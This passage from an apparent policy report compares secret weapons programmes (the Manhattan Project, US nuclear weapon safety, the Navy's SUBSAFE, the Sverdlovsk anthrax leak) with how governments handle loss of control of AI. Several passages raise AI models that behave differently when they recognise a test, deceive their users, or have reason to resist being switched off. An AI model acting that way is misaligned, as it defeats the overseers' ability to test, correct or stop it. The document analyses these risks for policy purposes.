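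Some evidence suggests that loss of control is not a high priority for the Chinese state. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report that AGI could lead to loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when American AI executives asked for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily called the request a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook". Both are state media, and neither addressed the substance of the warning. Chinese military writers are separately debating how to keep command of AI weapons, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the government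 has agreed to start talks with Washington, but neither the debate nor the talks add safety researchers.

Organisation is another weakness. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has one agency with both the technical capacity to test models and the authority to act on security questions. In China, the technical experts are at Tsinghua and in Shanghai, while the CAC and the security ministry have the authority. Zhou's appointment to chair a new AI safety working group at a national standards body is one of the few direct links between the two groups.

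Both readings can be largely right, because they are about different things. Officials have turned political concern into duties for companies fairly fast: about a year passed between the Politburo session and the agent policy, and a compulsory standard is now being drafted. They have not shown the same urgency about paying for research. Chinese leaders could change that much more easily than an American president, who has to persuade Congress. The sums would be small by the standards of Chinese industrial policy. Tripling the estimated cost of all the papers Concordia counted in 2024 would take 180 million yuan a year, or 3% of a year's share of the AI fund.

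The requirements in the agent standard may have a greater effect on companies' own spending. If officials require only permissions and off switches, developers can comply by hiring security engineers. If they also require evidence that an agent behaves the same way when it does not know it is being tested, as the boxed example in the framework implies they should, developers would have to do alignment research. Neither Chinese nor American laboratories yet know how to produce that evidence reliably.

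## How did classified weapons programmes treat safety?

Secret weapons programmes have varied widely in how they treated safety. After a submarine sank with 129 people aboard in 1963, the US Navy set up a system of checks that has worked well for decades. American engineers developed a cheap safety system for nuclear weapons in 1972, but only about half the stockpile had it by 1990. The Soviet military caused a fatal anthrax outbreak in 1979, and for about ten years Moscow blamed it on bad meat.

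No government has acknowledged running a secret project to build AGI, so classified weapons programmes are some of the closest evidence of how one might be run. In each case, it matters how much the government spent on safety, who could stop the work, and how secrecy affected both.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $1.9 billion. Historians usually break the total down by site and purpose, from $1.19 billion for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge to $27 million for heavy water, and the breakdown has no line for health or safety. Even so, doctors in a health division in Chicago and a medical section under the physician Stafford Warren set exposure limits, monitored workers and studied how plutonium affects the body.

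The gravest hazard the physicists considered was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release energy and heat more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Teller took the idea to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division and later described the episode in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

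To settle the question, the physicists compared two rates. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons give off radiation, so a reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They calculated

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A safety factor above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even if one could, the electrons would lose further energy to light, and the reaction would still fail. The physicists nevertheless called their argument complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and recommended more work.

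The Manhattan Project's formal report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats Hans Bethe's recollection that physicists had ruled out the danger before the test, when Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on it.

The people who checked the calculation that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project could review their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his superiors decided whether to test. The novelist Pearl Buck later reported that the physicist Arthur Compton had been ready to call for a halt if there was even a slight chance of ignition, so senior scientists may have had an informal veto. The calculation proved correct, but in 1954 weapon designers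 working under similar secrecy wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of about 6, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

The project was less careful with smaller risks. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking neutron-reflecting bricks by hand around a plutonium core when he dropped one. This set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the radiation killed him 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people and audible radiation monitors for such experiments, and began planning remote-controlled equipment. Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, holding it open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation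 exposure nine days later. Slotin was the laboratory's expert on the procedure, and none of the seven other people in the room stopped him. The laboratory ended the work by hand only after his death, and had staff operate the equipment from a distance.

Secrecy also protected people who did harm in the name of safety. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost certainly without informed consent, to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it. They wanted to use the results to set exposure limits for workers. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's civilian successor, directed staff not to release documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

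### Nuclear weapons that must always work and never misfire

Military commanders want a nuclear weapon to detonate whenever the president orders it and never at any other time. These demands conflict, because every extra lock that prevents an accident is another part that could fail in a war. A 1984 Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so safety measures could go only as far as military needs allowed.

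The earliest weapons avoided much of the safety problem because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) begins with these "separables". In the late 1950s designers began sealing the plutonium inside the explosives. This made weapons quicker to use, but it meant a fire, a crash or a bullet could set off the explosives with the plutonium already in place.

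Nuclear weapon designers addressed the risk of accidental nuclear explosions with one-point safety. A bomb reaches full force only if its explosives detonate at many points almost at once and squeeze the plutonium evenly. An accident would probably start the detonation at one point, so designers shape the weapon to produce almost no nuclear energy in that case. A rule set in 1968 allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a detonation at the worst single point produces a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The same year, the Pentagon limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident.

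#### Goldsboro and Damascus

In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage. The other broke apart in waterlogged farmland, where part of it remains. In a 1969 memo, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The memo did not become public until 2013.

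Stevens (2001), a Sandia safety engineer, reports in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better in the crash. The kits were in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the accident, it withdrew that type of bomb from use until the kits were installed. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that safety modifications reached weapons on time.

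Stevens could not discuss what investigators learned from the recovered parts. Almost four decades after the crash, classification rules still limited his unclassified account to a paragraph from an official summary. His history was an internal document that Sandia marked as not for distribution outside the laboratory.

The second accident happened in September 1980 at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A maintenance worker dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but its safety devices worked. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny to state officials that a warhead was there, so they had to plan an emergency response without knowing the main hazard.

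#### A safer arming system, eighteen years later

By 1972, Sandia's engineers had developed a better arming system, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which encloses the critical parts of the firing circuit in a barrier against stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only after an operator enters specific coded information, and the other only when the weapon goes through the motions of a real flight, such as a bomb's fall or a shell's spin. The circuit also needs a "weak link", a part that fails irreversibly in heat or crushing too mild to break the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before the heat can arm it.

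Congress commissioned a review in 1990 from three physicists with long experience of weapons policy, who published part of their findings as Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. The full unclassified version, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), gives the reasoning behind the design. Tests and analysis suggested that each strong link would fail in less than one accident in a thousand. Two of them together give

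0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million, which meets the 1968 standard if the two failures are independent. Suppose instead that one accident in 100,000 defeated both links through a shared cause. The total risk would be about eleven in a million, or eleven times the limit. The three physicists warned that nobody could confirm such small probabilities for every contingency.

| Safety feature | Main purpose | First fielded | Share of weapons, start of 1990 | Cost to the military |
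|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced detonation safety | Prevent an accidental nuclear explosion | 1977 | 52% | Relatively simple and inexpensive |
| Insensitive high explosive | Prevent the scattering of plutonium | 1979 | 25% | About a third less energy per pound |

The second feature, insensitive explosive, spread slowly partly because it reduced military performance. Using it in the Navy's Trident II missile would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, losing perhaps 10% of the range, or accepting a modestly smaller explosion. The Navy chose the older explosive in 1983. The arming system had no comparable military drawback, yet almost half the weapons still lacked it after 18 years. The panel attributed this to the limited budget of the programme for improving old weapons, in which officials gave priority to producing new ones. Weapons due for replacement stayed in service without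 the upgrade.

Sandia staff had tried to speed this up. In 1977 they drew up a plan to retire, modify or replace the weapons that worried them most, and the Energy Department sent it to the Pentagon. In March 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal but, according to Stevens, accepted only two of the proposed modifications. It asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17. Engineers eventually carried out three modification programmes, and the military reduced the remaining risk by changing deployments and retiring weapons early.

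#### Who could take a weapon out of service

The Energy Department and its predecessors designed the weapons, while the Pentagon held and operated them. The laboratories could sometimes get a weapon withdrawn quickly. In 1962 Sandia's engineers found that radio or radar emissions might trigger the main safety device in one type of bomb. The military put those bombs into storage until engineers replaced the device.

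The civilian side could also resist cost-cutting. In the mid-1970s a colonel proposed loading more plutonium weapons on each transport aircraft, arguing that fewer flights would mean fewer accidents and save $18 million a year. Scientists from the weapons laboratories answered that an accident with a larger load would be worse. The Pentagon official in charge shelved the proposal, and the civilian agency stopped flying such weapons, partly on the basis of its own risk study.

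On deployed weapons, however, the laboratories could only advise. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the group that studied its safety, and most of the members reported to that service. The House Armed Services Committee panel saw this as a conflict of interest that could affect careers. Sandia's representative had no vote. The Energy Department's senior weapons post had also lacked a permanent holder for more than three years, while two earlier reviews were calling for stronger leadership on safety.

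The panel's most troubling example was the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that the Air Force kept on bombers ready for take-off. From 1974, people in the programme warned repeatedly that a fire on board could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion, but the Air Force left many of the missiles on alert. In May 1990, Energy Department officials told senators that all the weapons were safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim in their testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). About two weeks later, with the problem now public, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert, which 16 years of classified warnings had not achieved.

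Production also came before safety in the weapons factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* describes a Reagan-era congressional investigation, which found that the weapons buildup had left the safety programme failing. The Energy Department was supervising its own plants. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to review their safety, but the board could only recommend changes, not order them.

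Defenders of the programme can point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the record on that score perfect over 45 years. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried the same chance *p* of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through them all without one would be

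(1 − p)^32

This stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 9%, so the record is consistent with a true risk of one in a million or a far higher one. The accidents also differed greatly, and some involved weapons without their nuclear material, which makes the record even weaker evidence. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, largely by retiring older weapons. The end of the Cold War made those retirements possible.

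### How the US Navy certifies its submarines

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy had no real doctrine on submarine safety at the time, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains its ships.

Investigators never established the exact cause of the sinking. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to Congress after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, contains the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. When the crew tried to blow the ballast tanks to rise, ice probably blocked the air pipes.

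The shipyard had received a warning about Thresher's silver-brazed joints, roughly 3,000 of which were exposed to the sea's full pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of these joints with a new ultrasonic method and found 14% substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The inspectors were allowed to test only as long as they did not delay the ship.

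The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. Its purpose is limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure that it can surface if water gets in. Other offices handle fires, weapons and the reactor. The certification process that Sullivan described works as follows:

1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into the contract for a new submarine or the work orders for a repair. They apply to a defined boundary of parts that are critical to staying watertight and surfacing.
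2. Workers keep signed records of each weld, test and material. The Navy calls this "objective quality evidence". Work without it cannot count towards certification, however good the work is.
3. The contractor and the Navy office supervising it each certify in writing that the work meets the requirements.
4. Auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and the records.
5. The programme manager assembles the evidence and presents it to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority, which sets the standards, and of the separate safety office must be present and agree. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
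6. The submarine goes on sea trials. The Navy then reviews the evidence again before allowing unrestricted operations.

Later repairs inside the boundary go through the same kind of signed control, and the Navy schedules regular inspections to keep the certificate valid. Only the technical authority, not the programme manager responsible for cost and schedule, can approve an exception to a technical standard.

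According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not certified under the SUBSAFE programme, because the Navy had postponed part of her safety work to return her to service sooner. Sullivan said the programme would not have prevented her loss. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine had been lost in the programme's first 50 years.

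Submarines were already getting safer before 1963, so the Navy's comparison is too generous. Between the end of the Second World War and Thresher's sinking, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years. At that rate it would have expected to lose about eight in the next 50 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been around 0.2%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though better designs and fewer submarines must account for part of it.

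The programme has also had failures. In the mid-1980s auditors found defects in certified work, and a senior review found that staff had become complacent and were treating standards as goals. The Navy did not set up the independent safety office until 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State pleaded guilty to falsifying strength tests on submarine hull steel over about three decades. Signed evidence gave no protection against a signer who lied. In 2012 a shipyard worker set a fire that put USS Miami permanently out of service, a hazard outside SUBSAFE's scope.

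Public records do not show what SUBSAFE costs, because the Navy pays for most of it through ordinary shipbuilding and repair contracts. If AI developers built safety into every contract in this way, their safety spending would also be hard to count.

Secrecy did little to stop the Navy learning from the loss of the submarine Thresher. The Navy withheld most of the inquiry's records from the public and began releasing them only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued. But it shared the lessons with the staff who needed them, and they must attend annual training where they watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

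### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and part in military laboratories. The 1979 leak came from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Reliable figures for what either branch spent on safety do not seem to be public.

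People and animals downwind began dying of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A team of American and Russian scientists visited in 1992 and 1993, interviewed families, and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin et al., 1994) showed that most victims had worked or lived in a narrow zone running from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction on a single day in early April. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and the true toll may have been higher.

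The cause of the leak is less certain. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. Alibekov did not work at Compound 19, and outside inspectors have never entered the site to check his account.

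Secrecy probably led to more deaths during the outbreak. The military did not tell even local health officials what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release, so doctors who knew the cause could have given antibiotics to people who had not yet developed symptoms.

The cover-up then protected the programme. The National Security Archive reports that American intelligence analysts found satellite evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 but could not prove their suspicions. An anonymous blog, *Anthrax in USSR* (2011), states that the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which later helped establish that the victims had inhaled the spores. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.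 Some Russian officials still blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

Only the military and the Party leadership could have stopped the work, and they could not admit the accident without admitting the treaty breach. An engineer who wanted better filters could not appeal to a regulator, a court or a newspaper. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for more than a decade after the accident.

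### What the safer programme had

SUBSAFE's staff can refuse to certify a submarine, and they are not responsible for its cost or delivery date. The nuclear weapons laboratories had good engineers and clear evidence, but the Pentagon could reject their advice for years. To address this weakness, the Drell panel proposed teams to challenge each weapon's design, with a direct route to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. It also wanted the Energy Department to chair the joint weapons council whenever the council discussed safety. These changes would have given safety staff better access to decision-makers without giving them a veto.

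Clear ownership helped the Navy too. One command sets the rules for submarines, certifies them and takes the blame if a certified one sinks. With nuclear weapons, two departments could each wait for the other to act. But in 1978 Stevens fought a draft agreement that he thought would put the Energy Department under the Pentagon on weapons safety, because the split gave the laboratories a reason and a right to object. A single owner with no independent checks would look more like Compound 19. A government that put a secret AI project under one department would need to keep the power to stop it outside that department.

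The Navy also had a disaster that it could not deny, because Thresher's loss was public within a day and plainly a failure of the Navy's own equipment. At Goldsboro the bombs did not explode, and the most alarming detail stayed secret. Stevens thought that weapon designers did not fully appreciate the danger from accidents until about six years after the crash, partly because the laboratories had nobody whose job was to act as their conscience. He favoured some secrecy on safety grounds, since detailed circuit diagrams in widely distributed manuals could help a saboteur. But secrecy harmed accident prevention when it kept facts from engineers, doctors and overseers.

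The programmes also differed in who suffered when safety failed. Submarine accidents kill the Navy's own people, and designers and senior managers often go along on sea trials. The Navy also loses an expensive ship it needs in a war. An unsafe submarine is a poor weapon, so improving safety mostly improves military effectiveness too. The victims of a nuclear accident or an anthrax leak could easily be civilians, and the military lost little by delaying precautions until an accident happened. Whether officials see an uncontrollable AI system as a bad weapon or as a risk worth taking for a better one could matter as much as how their organisations are structured.

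### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. SUBSAFE had a veto, a clear owner, a visible disaster and a military interest in safety all at once, so nobody can tell how well it would have worked without any one of them. Much of the evidence for its success comes from admirals who helped to run it.

The surviving records are a biased sample. Historians know about the switch at Goldsboro because the government released one memo, and about Sverdlovsk because the Soviet Union collapsed and two pathologists had kept evidence. Accidents that programmes successfully hid are missing from the record, which would make secret work look safer than it was. Well-run programmes with no accidents attract little attention, which would make secret work look more dangerous than it was. The first bias is probably larger, because officials have more reason to hide failures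 than successes.

Engineers in these programmes mostly understood the hazards they faced, such as the effects of water pressure on a pipe or radiation on a body, and accidents usually happened because they had neglected a known precaution. Physicists could address even the unfamiliar question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by estimating and comparing two quantities. Inspectors who tested 145 of Thresher's joints could draw reliable conclusions about the other 2,855, because a joint does not behave differently during an inspection. AI developers cannot assume the same of a model that may recognise a test, so a state project that copied SUBSAFE's rules would still have to work out what counts as evidence that a model is safe.

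## What do defence establishments say about losing control of AI?

When defence officials talk about losing control of AI, they usually mean that a weapon might attack the wrong target or that a machine might make a decision that a commander should make. Only a few public military documents cover a general AI system that people can no longer correct or stop, and none of them comes with a research budget.

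### Three meanings of control

Military writers use "control" for three different things, and a weapon can have one without the others.

| Meaning | How people lose it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision over force | A machine attacks without a person having made the judgement that law or policy requires | Rules on who must approve a weapon or an attack |
| Reliable behaviour | A weapon malfunctions, meets conditions nobody tested, or falls for an enemy's trick | Testing, fail-safes, limits on where and how long it operates |
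| Power to correct or stop | A general AI system carries on when people try to change or end what it is doing | Alignment and control research |

A landmine can reliably explode when someone steps on it, as its makers intended. But nobody decides to kill that particular person, and the army that laid the mine cannot stop it from exploding. AI safety researchers worry most about the second problem, losing the power to correct or stop a system.

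The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), mostly concerns the human decision to use force. It requires designers to make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it exempts mines. A Congressional Research Service analyst quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy act, explains that nobody has to control the weapon by hand. A person can assess the situation and decide to launch it, and the weapon can then operate on its own. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent.

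The directive also covers reliable behaviour. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, proposed principles for autonomous weapons in a CNAS (2021) report, and he too used "loss of control" for a weapon its operators can no longer control.

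Governments and campaigners disagree about what counts as a human decision. Some want "meaningful human control", while Washington prefers "human judgment". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot even agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Danzig's warning about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote the most direct warning from inside the defence world. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". He meant accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions between complex systems, and his warning covered synthetic biology as well as AI. His idea of losing control is broader than any of the three meanings, but it includes losing the power to stop a system, because he thought a military might be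 unable to regain control of a technology it had come to depend on.

Danzig accepted that the US had to seek military superiority, but argued that this would not make the country safe. Deterrence discourages enemies from attacking but does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new weapons soon after they appear, and may spend less on safety. He therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

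He also thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would be of little and declining benefit. A simple formula helps to explain how that could happen:

mistaken attacks = recommendations × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system recommends 100 targets a day, 10% of them wrong, and the officer reviewing them misses a fifth of the errors. Two mistaken attacks go ahead each day. A better system recommends 1,000 targets a day and is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officer has a tenth as long to check each one and misses 60% of the errors. Twelve mistaken attacks now go ahead each day, even though the system's error rate is a fifth of what it was and a person approves every strike.

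Danzig wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that can fail without causing a disaster. He also recommended working with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans. He admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which weakens his case for anyone writing a budget.

### "The risks of imperfect alignment"

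Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI and data on 9 January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a wartime-speed agenda. In one of them, he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Critics read Hegseth's statement as a decision to put speed ahead of AI alignment, and they may be right. But Pentagon officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices about a plan. On that reading, Hegseth was telling officials not to wait until everyone agreed. The neighbouring sentences, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, fit this reading because they are about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools.

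Whether Hegseth meant AI alignment matters less than it seems, because the offices that slow a project down include those that test weapons and review their legality. A critic writing for Inkstick complained that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability. If Hegseth did mean AI alignment, the sentence is strong evidence that a security race makes governments accept less of it.

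### Steerable, controllable and out of the vendor's hands

Five months later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, including its instructions on safety research. Trump ordered agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined all four terms.

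Two of the definitions apply to more than weapons. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is almost a definition of alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities, but he did not say how much to spend, and he made the whole memorandum subject to appropriations.

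He was more specific about another way of losing control. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. The requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the uses the company forbade. It also creates a safety problem. If a developer discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its users, it could not switch the model off on its own. Officials would have to understand the warning and act on it, and they know the model less well than its developer does.

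Two former officials were fairly positive about the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

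### A committee for AGI

Congress has asked the Pentagon to consider AGI directly. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act adopted the idea but renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Lawfare notes that Congress left AGI undefined.

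The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a strategy for adopting and governing such systems. According to the summary by Basumallik and colleagues, the strategy must include technical guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse". That wording covers human decision-making more clearly than systems that resist correction, although the committee could easily address both under its duty to reduce risks.

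Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so its members may meet just three or four times before their report is due on 31 January 2027, the day before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline. By the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. One senator, Jim Banks, had asked for a briefing and suggested topics about competition with China.

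A separate team must design a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027. The rule requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year, and excludes those used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have very few users. An experimental agent used by 50 specialists could therefore be the hardest system to control and still be exempt from assessment.

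The fiscal 2027 defence bills again concentrate on weapons. The Senate version would require human supervision, ways to intervene or terminate an operation, manual fail-safes, and records of how a system chose its targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators are working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

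The Senate's incident database could help alignment researchers if they were allowed to see it. Requiring a way to terminate an operation is also sensible, but an engineer can meet that requirement with a switch that works on today's drones. A switch might not work on an agent that had reason to avoid being turned off, and the senators did not fund research on that question.

### What Jay Clayton has said

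Clayton, the intelligence chief who runs the Super Intelligence Force, holds almost the opposite view to Danzig's. On his appointment in October, he told The Wall Street Journal, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that coming second would add to the dangers, particularly those from adversaries.

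Clayton has a reasonable point about misuse, since a country that leads in AI can find and fix weaknesses before its enemies exploit them. His argument is weaker on accidents. A lead gives a government time to work on safety only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, and Clayton had already rejected a pause. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares his approach to early aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety together. But American regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft, and no official has that power over an AI model.

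Clayton takes AI agents that hack outside systems seriously as a matter of legal responsibility. He held Anthropic responsible for its agents' visa applications and said in the same interview that he did not want to hold developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). After the Force's first meeting he spoke mainly about espionage, cyberattacks and open models, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of an interview. The Force has set up groups on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement, and the president's science advisers will study the risks with help from Nobel laureates. Clayton has not yet publicly treated the possibility that nobody could correct an advanced system as a problem separate from these.

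### Chinese military writing

Officers and scholars linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have written about unreliable AI for years, mostly in journals that few outsiders read. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found worries about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and AI that commanders could not trust. In an earlier CSET review, Ryan Fedasiuk found concern that AI could upset strategic stability or escalate a conflict by accident.

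Other PLA writers have been more willing to let machines take over. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that some of them expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders who believe this have a reason to remove people from decisions, even if they doubt the machine. None of this writing is official doctrine, and outsiders see only what translators select. But it does show that Chinese officers disagree about how far to trust AI, much as American officers do.

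Most of the reported worries concern reliable behaviour. The clearest official Chinese wording on a system that people cannot stop comes from diplomats. At United Nations talks in 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of the autonomous weapons it wanted to regulate:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
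4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The third and fifth characteristics closely match what AI safety researchers fear. But if the rules cover only weapons with all five, as many analysts understand the proposal, they will cover almost none. A drone that chooses its own victims would not be covered if its crew could switch it off. The definition lets Beijing condemn uncontrollable weapons while its armed forces develop nearly all other kinds.

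China's People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, and political officers work beside commanders to keep units loyal. A machine that acted on its own judgement would therefore be a political problem for the Party as well as a military one. This concern could lead to research on how models form goals, or only to stricter approval rules.

### Nuclear weapons and the new dialogue

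Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. It was a small concession for both, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The two presidents also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement covers only who decides to launch. A president could keep sole authority to launch while depending on AI to judge whether missiles were on the way. If the AI gave a false warning, the president would be deciding on bad information. The Senate's defence bill has a similar gap. Liang notes that it would ban AI from deciding to launch but omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

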